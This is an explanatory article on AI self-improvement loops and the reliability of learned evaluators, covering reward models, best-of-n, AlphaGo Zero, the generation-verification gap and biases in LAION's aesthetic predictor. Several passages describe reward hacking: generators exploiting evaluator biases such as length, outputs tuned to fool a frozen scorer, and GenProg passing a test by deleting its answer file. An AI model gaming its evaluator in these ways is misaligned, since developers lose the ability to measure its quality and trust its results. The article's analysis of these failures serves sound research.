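# Self-improvement in AI systems and the reliability of learned evaluators

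## Learned evaluators and the self-improvement loop

A learned evaluator is a model, trained on data, that scores an AI system's outputs or picks the better of two. Developers use one when no formula measures quality, as with the helpfulness of an answer or the appeal of an image. Because it can score millions of outputs cheaply, developers can also use it in training. The system produces many outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the developer trains the system on the ones that scored well. Repeating these steps creates a self-improvement loop. Whether the system improves depends on how closely the scores match the quality people care about.

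*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly improves its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. This definition allows outside evaluators and teacher models. It only requires that the loop run automatically after a developer starts it.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer automatically. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many open-ended tasks have no automatic verifier of overall quality, and that one query can have several good responses. Developers turn to learned evaluators for these tasks.

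### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better captions for photographs. Given a photo of a dog on a surfboard, the model (the generator) writes eight captions, which differ because it draws each word at random from a probability distribution. An evaluator scores each caption against the photo, giving, say, 0.3, 1.1, −0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 0.2, 0.7 and −1.0. The developer's program keeps the fifth caption, which has the highest score, and discards the rest.

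After doing the same for a few thousand photos, the program trains the generator on the winning captions as if people had written them, which makes the generator more likely to produce each one when given its photo. The next turn starts from the updated generator, whose captions should score higher on average.

No person looked at a caption during that turn. The generator became more likely to write whatever the winning captions had in common. If accurate captions tended to win, it becomes more accurate. If the evaluator overrates cheerful adjectives, the generator uses more of them, and the average score still rises. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises through the evaluator's errors, with no gain in true quality. True quality means whatever the score should measure, usually the considered judgement of a stated group of people. A generator can also score its own captions.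 The gain in true quality from filtering them by those scores is called the generation-verification gap.

### How an evaluator arrives at a number

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on pairs of outputs for which a person has chosen the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labelers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs.

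Choices between pairs are not numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices probable, by minimising the average over all pairs of

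loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

If the half-trained reward model scores two captions at 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, so the formula gives the higher-scored caption a 73% chance of being the labeler's choice. If the labeler chose it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeler chose the other caption, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order nearly three times as strongly.

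The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. This allowed the InstructGPT team to shift its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The winning caption's score of 1.6 has no meaning on its own, but because it is higher than the other seven scores, the model predicts that people like these labelers would prefer that caption.

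Aesthetic scorers, which predict how much people will like an image, can be much simpler. LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets, trained scorers on people's ratings of how much they liked images, from 1 to 10. In the first version, a separate network, OpenAI's CLIP, converts the image into a list of numbers, and the scorer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The scorer does not receive the user's request, so a beautiful image can score highly even if it shows the wrong thing.

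A language-model judge is a general language model that a developer prompts with instructions and the material to assess. It needs no new layer and often no extra training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested two common formats, in which the judge either compares two answers or grades a single one. In recent training work, the judge often applies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) computes the reward in a typical way, by adding up the weights of the criteria that the output meets and dividing by the total of the positive weights. For example, if a caption rubric gives 3 points for naming the animal, 2 for mentioning the setting and −2 for inventing a detail, a caption that does all three earns (3 + 2 − 2) / 5, or 0.6.

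In the *MatrixReward* (2026) experiment, one language model wrote three to five criteria for each of 2,560 queries, a second judged eight responses per query, and a third, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on the resulting rewards.

Developers can also do without a separate evaluator by training the generator directly on human-labelled pairs, so that its own output probabilities define the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes such methods, including direct preference optimisation, as implicit reward models. It notes that these implicit rewards generally predict preferences less well than explicit reward models do.

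### Ways of pushing the score up

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from an unchanged generator and returns the one with the highest score, so it takes n times as much computation per answer. Researchers measure how far this moves the output distribution with the KL divergence, which is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old. Many papers give its value as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The paper also showed that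 the selected output beats a single ordinary draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 89% for n = 8, as judged by the same evaluator.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. It raises the probability of high-scoring outputs and lowers that of low-scoring ones, over many small updates. Left unchecked, this can carry the generator a long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

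reward = r(output) − β · log(new probability / original probability)

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the generator from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The constant β sets the penalty's strength. In the ideal solution, each output's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is its score. With β = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies an output's relative probability by 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so even a tiny scoring error can determine what the generator writes.

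The caption example uses training on selected outputs. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sample K outputs per prompt, keep the one with the highest reward, fine-tune the generator on the selected outputs and repeat. The generator gradually learns to produce in one sample what used to take K. Only the ranking of the outputs matters, so the method is not sensitive to the scale of the scores. The developer can also read the selected outputs before training on them and may notice reward hacking. *GUIDE* (2025) applied the method to advice on research ideas, with 16 candidates for each of 1,000 hypotheses taken from conference submissions. Developers also combine methods. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used this kind of training alone for several versions of its chat model, then added reinforcement learning on top.

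All of these methods favour outputs that score well, even when the evaluator is wrong about them. A reward model is trained on a finite number of comparisons, and continuing to raise its score eventually lowers the true quality of the outputs. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes it as its starting point.

### AlphaGo Zero and the external check

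AlphaGo Zero, the best-known success of self-improvement, looks at first like a counterexample to that worry because it optimised very hard against a learned evaluator. The program, from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go from random play, with no human games to copy. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described it as "its own teacher".

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain the mechanism. A neural network looks at a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and a value v, its estimate of whether the current player will win, from −1 to +1. A search procedure runs 1,600 simulations before each move, using v to judge the positions it reaches, and produces improved move probabilities π. The program plays a whole game against itself this way. Then the rules of Go determine the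 winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where the last term discourages large network weights. Suppose the network valued a position at 0.8 and the player went on to lose. The first term is then (−1 − 0.8)², or 3.24, against 0.04 for a win, and training pushes the value of such positions sharply down.

The caption loop has no equivalent of that first term. If the network overrates some kind of position, the search steers towards it, the program loses games there, and those lost games enter the next round of training. The program therefore gets the most evidence about the errors that attract it. After about three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

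A caption generator can likewise drift towards captions that its evaluator overrates, but if the evaluator is frozen, nothing in the loop reveals the error. Revealing it would require an external check, meaning a test that the system did not learn, such as the result of a game, a proof checker or a fresh rating from a person.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Go's final score can reveal when a network that better matches experts is the weaker player, but captions have no such score.

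External checks also have faults. One test for GenProg, a program that repaired software by trial and error, compared a program's output with a stored file of correct answers, and GenProg passed by deleting the file. This is also reward hacking in the broad sense, but the flaw was in hand-written code, so a programmer could fix it. A learned evaluator has no faulty line to rewrite because its errors come from gaps in its training data, and a model can exploit them with an ordinary-looking caption, without tampering with anything.

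### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call an evaluator reliable may mean that it is repeatable, giving the same verdict when asked again. A reward model with fixed weights is almost automatically repeatable, since the same text produces the same number. Language-model judges often fall short because their verdict can change when the two answers swap places. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties and such inconsistent verdicts, and on 66% when both were included and counted as ties.

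A separate question is validity, or whether the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Researchers usually test this by checking how often the evaluator agrees with people on outputs not used in training. On summaries of news articles, a kind of text it had not trained on, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). In 97.2% of cases, it also preferred an original summary to a copy with the participants' roles reversed.

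An evaluator can pass both tests and still lack robustness under optimisation, the property that its scores keep tracking true quality on outputs selected or trained to score well. The same team trained summarisers against a reward model, an earlier one than the model behind the 66.5% figure, using progressively weaker KL penalties, which allowed more optimisation. They then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labelers preferred them less often, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall when they replaced the human labelers with a large reward model and optimised against smaller ones trained on its choices.

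A reward model can agree well with people overall and still have a bias that a generator can exploit, such as a preference for length. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Such a bias has little effect on agreement across a mixed test set, but a generator in training can lengthen every summary it writes, and theirs did write longer ones. Correcting for length lowered the human preference for the trained models' summaries by about five percentage points, but people still preferred those of the larger trained model about 65% of the time, so most of the gain did not come from length.

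Testing a finished system with the evaluator that trained it would miss this kind of problem. In the *MatrixReward* experiments, the same language model supplied the training reward and judged all four benchmarks. A higher benchmark score could mean better writing or writing better fitted to that one judge, and distinguishing the two requires a different judge or a human reader.

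## Is judging easier than producing?

A self-improvement loop without an external check can only work if a model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. The case for such loops rests on four premises:

1. A model can tell better from worse among its own outputs.
2. Selecting outputs by that judgement raises their average quality.
3. Training on the selected outputs carries the gain into the model.
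4. The judgement stays accurate on the new outputs that the trained model produces.

The first three premises describe a single turn of the loop, and researchers have tested them fairly directly. Premise 4 covers every later turn, and it can fail when a generator is heavily optimized against a fixed evaluator, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summarization models.

### The generation-verification gap

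Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, combined the first two premises into one measurable quantity. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the outputs of a generator f. A verifier g, which is their term for the evaluator, scores those outputs, and a weight function w turns each score into a weight. Reweighting the outputs this way gives a new distribution, f[w(g)]. The generation-verification gap is the difference in average quality:

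gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

In the simplest version, an accepted output gets a weight of 1 and a rejected output gets 0. The gap is then the average quality of accepted outputs minus the average quality of all outputs. When a model judges its own work, f and g are the same.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the model, judging its own answers, accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 24 percentage points over the original 40%. The judge makes many mistakes, but it still helps because it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A judge that accepted both at the same rate would leave the share at 40%.

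More generally, if a share p of the answers is right, and the judge accepts right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The sign of the gap depends only on whether a exceeds b. Its size also depends on p, because filtering does little for a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The judge in the example would raise a model's accuracy from 1% to only 2.6%.

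A judge's accuracy can therefore be misleading. If 90% of the answers are right and the judge accepts everything, its verdicts are 90% accurate, but it rejects none of the wrong answers and the gap is zero. This is a practical worry because when Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10.

The formula also makes strong models look bad at self-improvement, since a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap as well, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible. In the worked example, the model gains 24 of a possible 60 points, a relative gap of 40%.

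### Which models can judge their own work

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven generations of open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and then judged each answer once. The judging took several forms. In one, the researchers used the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote out its reasoning and then a score or a verdict. They also ran knockout tournaments between answers. The main tests were 1,320 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 5,000 harder ones from the MATH benchmark.

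The smallest models, Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion, had a zero or negative gap under nearly every form of judging, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing before judging. Under some forms of judging, including written reasoning followed by a score, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that compute.

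Larger models removed a larger share of their remaining errors, but the absolute gap showed no such trend, and they did not reliably gain more points per turn. When Qwen-2 72B filtered its own GSM8K answers using written reasoning and a score, accuracy rose by 2.3 points. When it filtered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers, accuracy rose by 21.6 points. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points when the small model filtered the large model's answers. Catching a weak model's mistakes is much easier than catching a strong model's, which is discouraging for a developer whose best generator is also the best available judge.

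A check that is easy in principle may still be hard for a particular model, as Sudoku shows. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists Sudoku among puzzles that take a long time to solve but are "trivial to check". Song and colleagues gave their models 288 four-by-four Sudokus. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's score from 8.8% to about 26%, a far bigger gain than in mathematics, but none of the smaller Qwen-2 models benefited.

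The shortage of right answers does not seem to explain this. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% of the puzzles. If its successes were spread evenly, the mediocre judge from the worked example would have added about 3 points, but the measured gap was slightly below zero. A model has to learn to carry out even a short checking procedure, and Song and colleagues suspect that the models saw plenty of mathematics checking during pre-training but very little Sudoku checking.

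On trivia, even the largest models gained less than one point from checking their own answers. Song and colleagues used 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, on which the Qwen-2 models scored between 6.5% and 41.5%. Their explanation is that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so checking its answer adds little.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate that explanation in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact, and to reject a false version of it, before they could state it unprompted. The gap usually closed with more training, so it exists mainly for half-learned facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither recognise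 nor recall the answer for thinly documented events, could only recognise it for events with more coverage, and could do both for events with more coverage still.

These results can both be right. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the false answers themselves, while the models in the trivia test had to reject their own mistakes. That is harder because the models had presumably rated those answers as plausible when they produced them. A self-improvement loop depends on a model's ability to reject its own mistakes.

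Davidson and colleagues also found that models retrained on a changed fact gave the new answer when asked, but confirmed both the old and the new answer as correct. A judge with this flaw would accept outdated answers.

### Leike, Christiano and Wentworth

AI safety researchers debated premise 1 before most of these measurements existed. They wanted to know whether people could safely delegate research to AI systems. That depends on whether people can check the results.

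Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike called this "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including alignment research. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in so much code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

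Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, argues that recognising a good paper, a working chip or a sound physical theory takes far less skill than producing one, even in fields with no formal test.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disagrees. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he attributes to Christiano the belief that verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense. If that were true, Wentworth writes, delegation would be "fundamentally viable in some deep, general sense".

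One of Wentworth's objections is that the intuition that judging is easier than producing comes from a biased sample. People often cite NP, a class of computational problems defined by having solutions that a computer can check quickly. Outside NP, judging can be harder than producing. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

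Christiano replies that the person who asked for the program can reject any program unless it is obvious that it halts, and can ask for a clearer one. Wentworth answers that this gives little protection against someone searching for work that looks fine but isn't. Flaws that fool everybody also go uncounted, so rarely seeing them is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano responds by looking at fields where flaws eventually come to light, such as software security, where a successful attack shows that a flaw exists. Christiano would be more worried by flaws that remain hard to recognise after someone has pointed them out.

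Wentworth also argues that much of expertise is knowing what to look at. A novice reviewing a program may just check that it runs, while an experienced programmer will also ask how easily a colleague could change it next year. The novice's check is easier than writing the program, but it covers only part of what makes the program good.

A training loop can apply Christiano's advice to send doubtful work back. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had a model judge each of its own answers several times and kept only the answers on which the verdicts mostly agreed. The remaining verdicts became more accurate as they required more agreement.

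Leike's bug example is harder to reproduce in a loop, because it relies on someone pointing to a specific flaw and a reward model returns only a number. Wentworth's adversary, however, appears without anyone intending it, since training to maximise a score also produces outputs that fool the scorer. The positive gaps in mathematics therefore support Leike and Christiano about a generator's ordinary outputs, but they are little evidence about the outputs of a generator that has trained against the judge.

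### Proofs, essays and pictures

The answer also depends on what is being judged. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, where a solution is hard to find but easy to test, and from aesthetic ones, where people recognise quality they could not produce or even explain.

Proofs are the clearest computational case. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so the loop needs no learned evaluator. Checking proofs in ordinary prose is less reliable. Mathematicians can often follow a proof that they would never have found, but they accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error, even though checking it was presumably easier than inventing it.

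A reader can prefer one of two essays without being able to write either. Judging an essay fully takes more work, because the reader has to check whether the claims are true, whether the argument follows, and what the writer has left out. Noticing omissions requires knowledge that isn't on the page, which is Wentworth's point about expertise.

Pictures seem to be the easiest to judge. Someone can tell in a second whether they like an image, and if the aim is to please that person, their reaction is the standard. An aesthetic scorer relies only on other people's ratings of other images, so how easily people judge pictures tells us little about how well the scorer does.

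Models seem to have some aesthetic gap. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that language models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without being able to match them. But the size of the gap is hard to measure, because only human raters can supply J for essays and pictures. Song and colleagues used only tasks whose answers a program could mark, so their evidence for the first two premises comes from the kind of task where developers least need a learned evaluator.

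### Carrying the gain into the model

Premise 3 says that training on the selected outputs makes the model itself better. Song and colleagues express this as a bound:

J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

Here ε is the quality lost because the trained model copies the selected outputs imperfectly. They note that this loss is often small. In some of their runs, accuracy rose by more than the gap, but the extra gain came from the models learning the answer format that the marking program expected rather than from any improvement in their mathematics.

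*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory of self-improvement training called sharpening. A model already gives some probability to good answers and can often recognise them. Sharpening shifts probability towards the responses the model rates highly, so it usually writes answers that it previously wrote only sometimes.

Their theory uses the simplest possible self-rating, the probability that the model gives to a whole response. A model writes one word at a time and often doesn't produce its most probable response, so this rating isn't circular. Suppose a model starts an answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 30%. After B, the model always writes the same ending, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Picking the most likely word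 at each step leads to A and misses the most likely answer. Finding the most probable response can be extremely hard for long texts, while computing the probability of a given response is quick.

To test the idea, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question from a model, kept the most probable one and trained the model on it. They compared the trained model with the original, which picked the most likely word at each step. The accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose in relative terms by 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and only 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on MATH, with a wide margin of error. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they use the best version saved during each training run. Still, they show that training can give a model at least part of the gain from selection.

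A response's probability is also a flawed measure of its quality. Short answers tend to be more probable than long ones, and in some cases choosing among more responses lowered accuracy. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the selection favoured short answers that skipped the working.

Sharpening can only amplify what the model already does occasionally. Huang and colleagues quantify this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the best response. The coefficient is 20 for a model that gives its best response to each prompt one time in 20, and it rises as those responses become rarer. They proved that any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs, in the worst case, more samples as this coefficient grows. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this limit for some simple kinds of model.

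When the models were sampled 50 times per question, at least one answer was nearly always correct. This may overstate their coverage, because some of the tests were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and 50 varied guesses at such a question will usually include the right answer.

### Can a closed loop add anything?

A well-known objection to this is that a closed loop takes in no information from outside, so it is unclear how the model could learn anything from it. The mathematical form of the objection is the data-processing inequality. If everything a model contains about the world came from its training data, then nothing computed from the model alone can carry more information about the world than the model already does, even if the computation includes sampling at random and training on the results.

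Huang and colleagues accept the inequality and reply that the improvement is computational. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them takes work. Someone who has written them down can use them again without repeating that work. Similarly, a model may contain the knowledge needed for an answer without being able to produce that answer reliably. A self-improvement loop can do the work once and train the model on the result.

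This reply works for problems that a model can solve by reasoning from information it already has. It doesn't help when the model lacks the necessary facts. For example, a model can't work out last week's lottery numbers by reflection. The reply also doesn't settle how much usable knowledge a self-improvement loop can extract in practice.

Qi and colleagues measured that with logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. They trained models on puzzles with two or three characters and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. The model always wrote the candidate answers. It also judged them in the closed loop, while an answer key labelled them in the comparison.

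Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, started at 31.0%. One round of training on its own verdicts raised this to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% using the answer key, so self-judging produced about three-fifths of the answer key's gain. The gap grew in the second round, when self-judging brought the model to 43.3% at best, while using the answer key for that round brought it to 53.2%. More elaborate closed loops, with repeated rounds or puzzles ordered from easy to hard, reached at most 44.8%.

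The results depended heavily on model size. The 1-billion-parameter version improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 12-billion-parameter version reached 52.8% when it could criticise and revise its answers, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with the answer key. So a capable enough model can nearly replace the key on puzzles where the correct verdict follows from the text by logic alone, though this takes a lot of computation. When Qi and colleagues tried closed loops on more realistic reasoning benchmarks, the gains were modest and performance sometimes fell.

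The weak second rounds need explaining, because simple arithmetic predicts larger gains. If the judge in the worked example kept accepting 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, repeated rounds would raise the model's accuracy from 40% to 64%, 83% and then 93%. But on GSM8K, Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for large models as for small ones.

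The arithmetic is wrong because a judge's mistakes aren't random. Suppose the 30% of wrong answers it accepts are the convincing ones, which it would accept every time. One round of filtering removes the rest. If the trained model then produces only the kinds of answer that passed, the same judge will reject none of them. Yang and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, likewise treat the gap as depending on the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of both generator and verifier.

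### Checking the update instead of the answer

So far the evaluator has judged single answers. A developer could also let the system propose changes to itself, such as new code or new weights, and have an automatic gate accept only improvements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that, in the general case, no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every change that improves the system and reject every change that doesn't.

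The proof constructs a replacement program that the gate misjudges. The current program scores 0. The replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the replacement's own code. If the gate accepts, the replacement outputs 0, which is no improvement, and if the gate rejects, it outputs 1, which is an improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

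Several obvious repairs fail:

- **Searching instead of judging.** Suppose the gate only has to find one improvement among the proposals whenever there is one. The same trick works, because a proposal can depend on what the search returns.
- **Randomness.** Suppose the gate may flip coins and err up to a third of the time. An ordinary program could run through every possible sequence of flips and take the likelier verdict, which would give a perfect gate after all.
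- **Secrecy.** If the gate's code is hidden, the system may be unable to write the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists.

The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of the required kind.

Either half of the guarantee is easy to meet alone, since a gate can reject every change to avoid accepting bad ones or accept every change to avoid missing good ones. The Gödel machine, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a more useful compromise. It rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will help, so it makes no false approvals, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) also prove, in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, that improvement is undecidable in general. They observe that practical systems have replaced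 such proofs with statistical tests.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible program, but this is no reason to expect self-improvement to fail. A loop can improve on average under much weaker conditions. The judge in the worked example fails both requirements and still raises the share of right answers.

Guarantees are also possible again if the developer sets limits. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each one and another for running it. The gate can then try them all and pick one that beats the current program's score within the time limit, if any does. The trick from the proof no longer works, because the candidate would run out of time trying to run the whole gate inside itself.

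The guarantee now applies to the score under the time limit, which may not be the score the developer cares about. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no trickery. A program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to count, so its timed score is 0. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and wrong on another. After five updates, the gate has correctly approved every step and the timed score has risen to 5, but the program can now solve only five of the tasks, even without a time limit. Occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

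## Evaluators trained on few ratings

Pictures have no correct scores to check against, so an evaluator has to learn from people's ratings, and people get tired of rating. This problem predates modern image generators. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims presented a program that evolved images from simple random shapes while a user guided it. In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) tried to automate the guidance by training neural networks to learn a user's preferences, so that the program could evolve pictures like the ones the user would have arrived at. They reported successes and shortcomings for five network designs. Their system already combined a generator, a learned evaluator and repeated selection, but the evaluator could learn only from the pictures a person was willing to judge.

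### A scorer built on 5,000 ratings

In 2022, LAION fitted the first version of its LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to 5,000 ratings. So few ratings could produce a usable scorer because most of the learning had already happened in the training of CLIP, the network that turns each image into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and their captions, adjusting it until an image and its own caption produced similar lists. An image's list, called its embedding, therefore reflects the picture's content and style. The list has 768 entries in the version of CLIP that LAION used, so LAION only had to find 769 numbers, a weight for each entry plus a constant.

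The 5,000 ratings came from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a collection of AI-generated pictures that volunteers scored from 1 to 10. LAION used the scorer trained on these ratings to pick the 8 million and the 120 million highest-scoring images from its collection of web images with English text. The larger selection has 24,000 images for every rating used in training.

For version 2, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, added more ratings and tried several kinds of network. Some predicted the ratings with slightly lower error than a linear model, but Schuhmann chose the linear model because its ranking of the web images looked best to him. Of 2.37 billion images with English captions, about 600 million scored 5 or more, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained its first version on them. Researchers have also used the predictor to grade generated images, so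 they can use the same predictor to select a generator's training data and then to grade its output.

### Who gave the ratings

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced version 2 back to three sets of ratings:

| Rating set | Images | Mean ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 210.1 | Members of a photography contest website |
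| SAC | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings in SAC. In both SAC and LAION-Logos, the median image has one rating. Taylor and colleagues write that a "single person" chose most of the ratings in these two sets. This seems to mean that most images had only one rater, not that one individual did most of the rating. The size of the logo set is also uncertain, since LAION gave it as 15,000 images in its announcement.

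AVA supplies more than 99% of the individual votes but only 60% of the images. Schuhmann included each dataset once and trained on average scores, so one volunteer's rating of a generated picture counted about as much as the average of 210 votes on a photograph.

The votes also measure different things. Members of the contest website judged how well a photograph did within a themed challenge, not only how much they liked it, and photographs in challenges about subjects such as fear tended to get lower scores. A scorer trained on those scores may learn to rate frightening pictures lower, even good ones.

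The wording of LAION's question may matter less. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, asked people to judge 20 images of buildings in several ways. Rating how much they liked each image gave much the same results as rating its aesthetic value or choosing between two images at a time. Ranking ten images worked badly, and only 6 of 19 participants produced similar rankings when they repeated the task. The samples were small, so the experiments could have missed modest differences between the questions.

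### What the predictor scores highly

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Of these, 177 (about 1 in 1,400) scored 6.5 or more, a common cutoff for high quality. The cutoff is strict, and the web images that LAION scored passed it even less often. About 1 in 3,800 of them did.

The passing images came from western or Japanese artists, and two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, account for 55 of them. None of the 13,054 images of Islamic art or the 6,191 images of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas passed. This may be partly because the predictor favours flat pictures over photographs of objects, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. European sculpture and decorative art also did badly, with only one of 37,709 images passing.

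In WikiArt, a collection of mostly modern Western art, realistic styles scored best, which flatness can't explain. Scores reached 6.5 for 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, but for only 1 of 762 works by Pablo Picasso.

Among the web images, those with captions mentioning women scored above the cutoff more often than chance would predict, and those with captions mentioning men did so less often. Taylor and colleagues connect this to the male gaze in western art. Captions alone can't show whether images score higher because they depict women or because they are the kind of portrait photograph in which women often appear. Either way, a developer who trains on the selected images uses a larger share of pictures of women than the original set contained.

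An audit like this shows which pictures a scorer rates highly, but the public might like the same ones, since many people would rather hang a Cortès than a Picasso. In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) checked validity more directly by comparing the predictor's scores with the average ratings of 3,000 photographs, each rated by about 25 people. The rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation, was 0.62. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the predictor would score the better-liked of two random photographs higher about 72% of the time. On 1,000 other photographs, the correlation was 0.40, which corresponds to about 64% of pairs, though an average of only five people's ratings is noisier.

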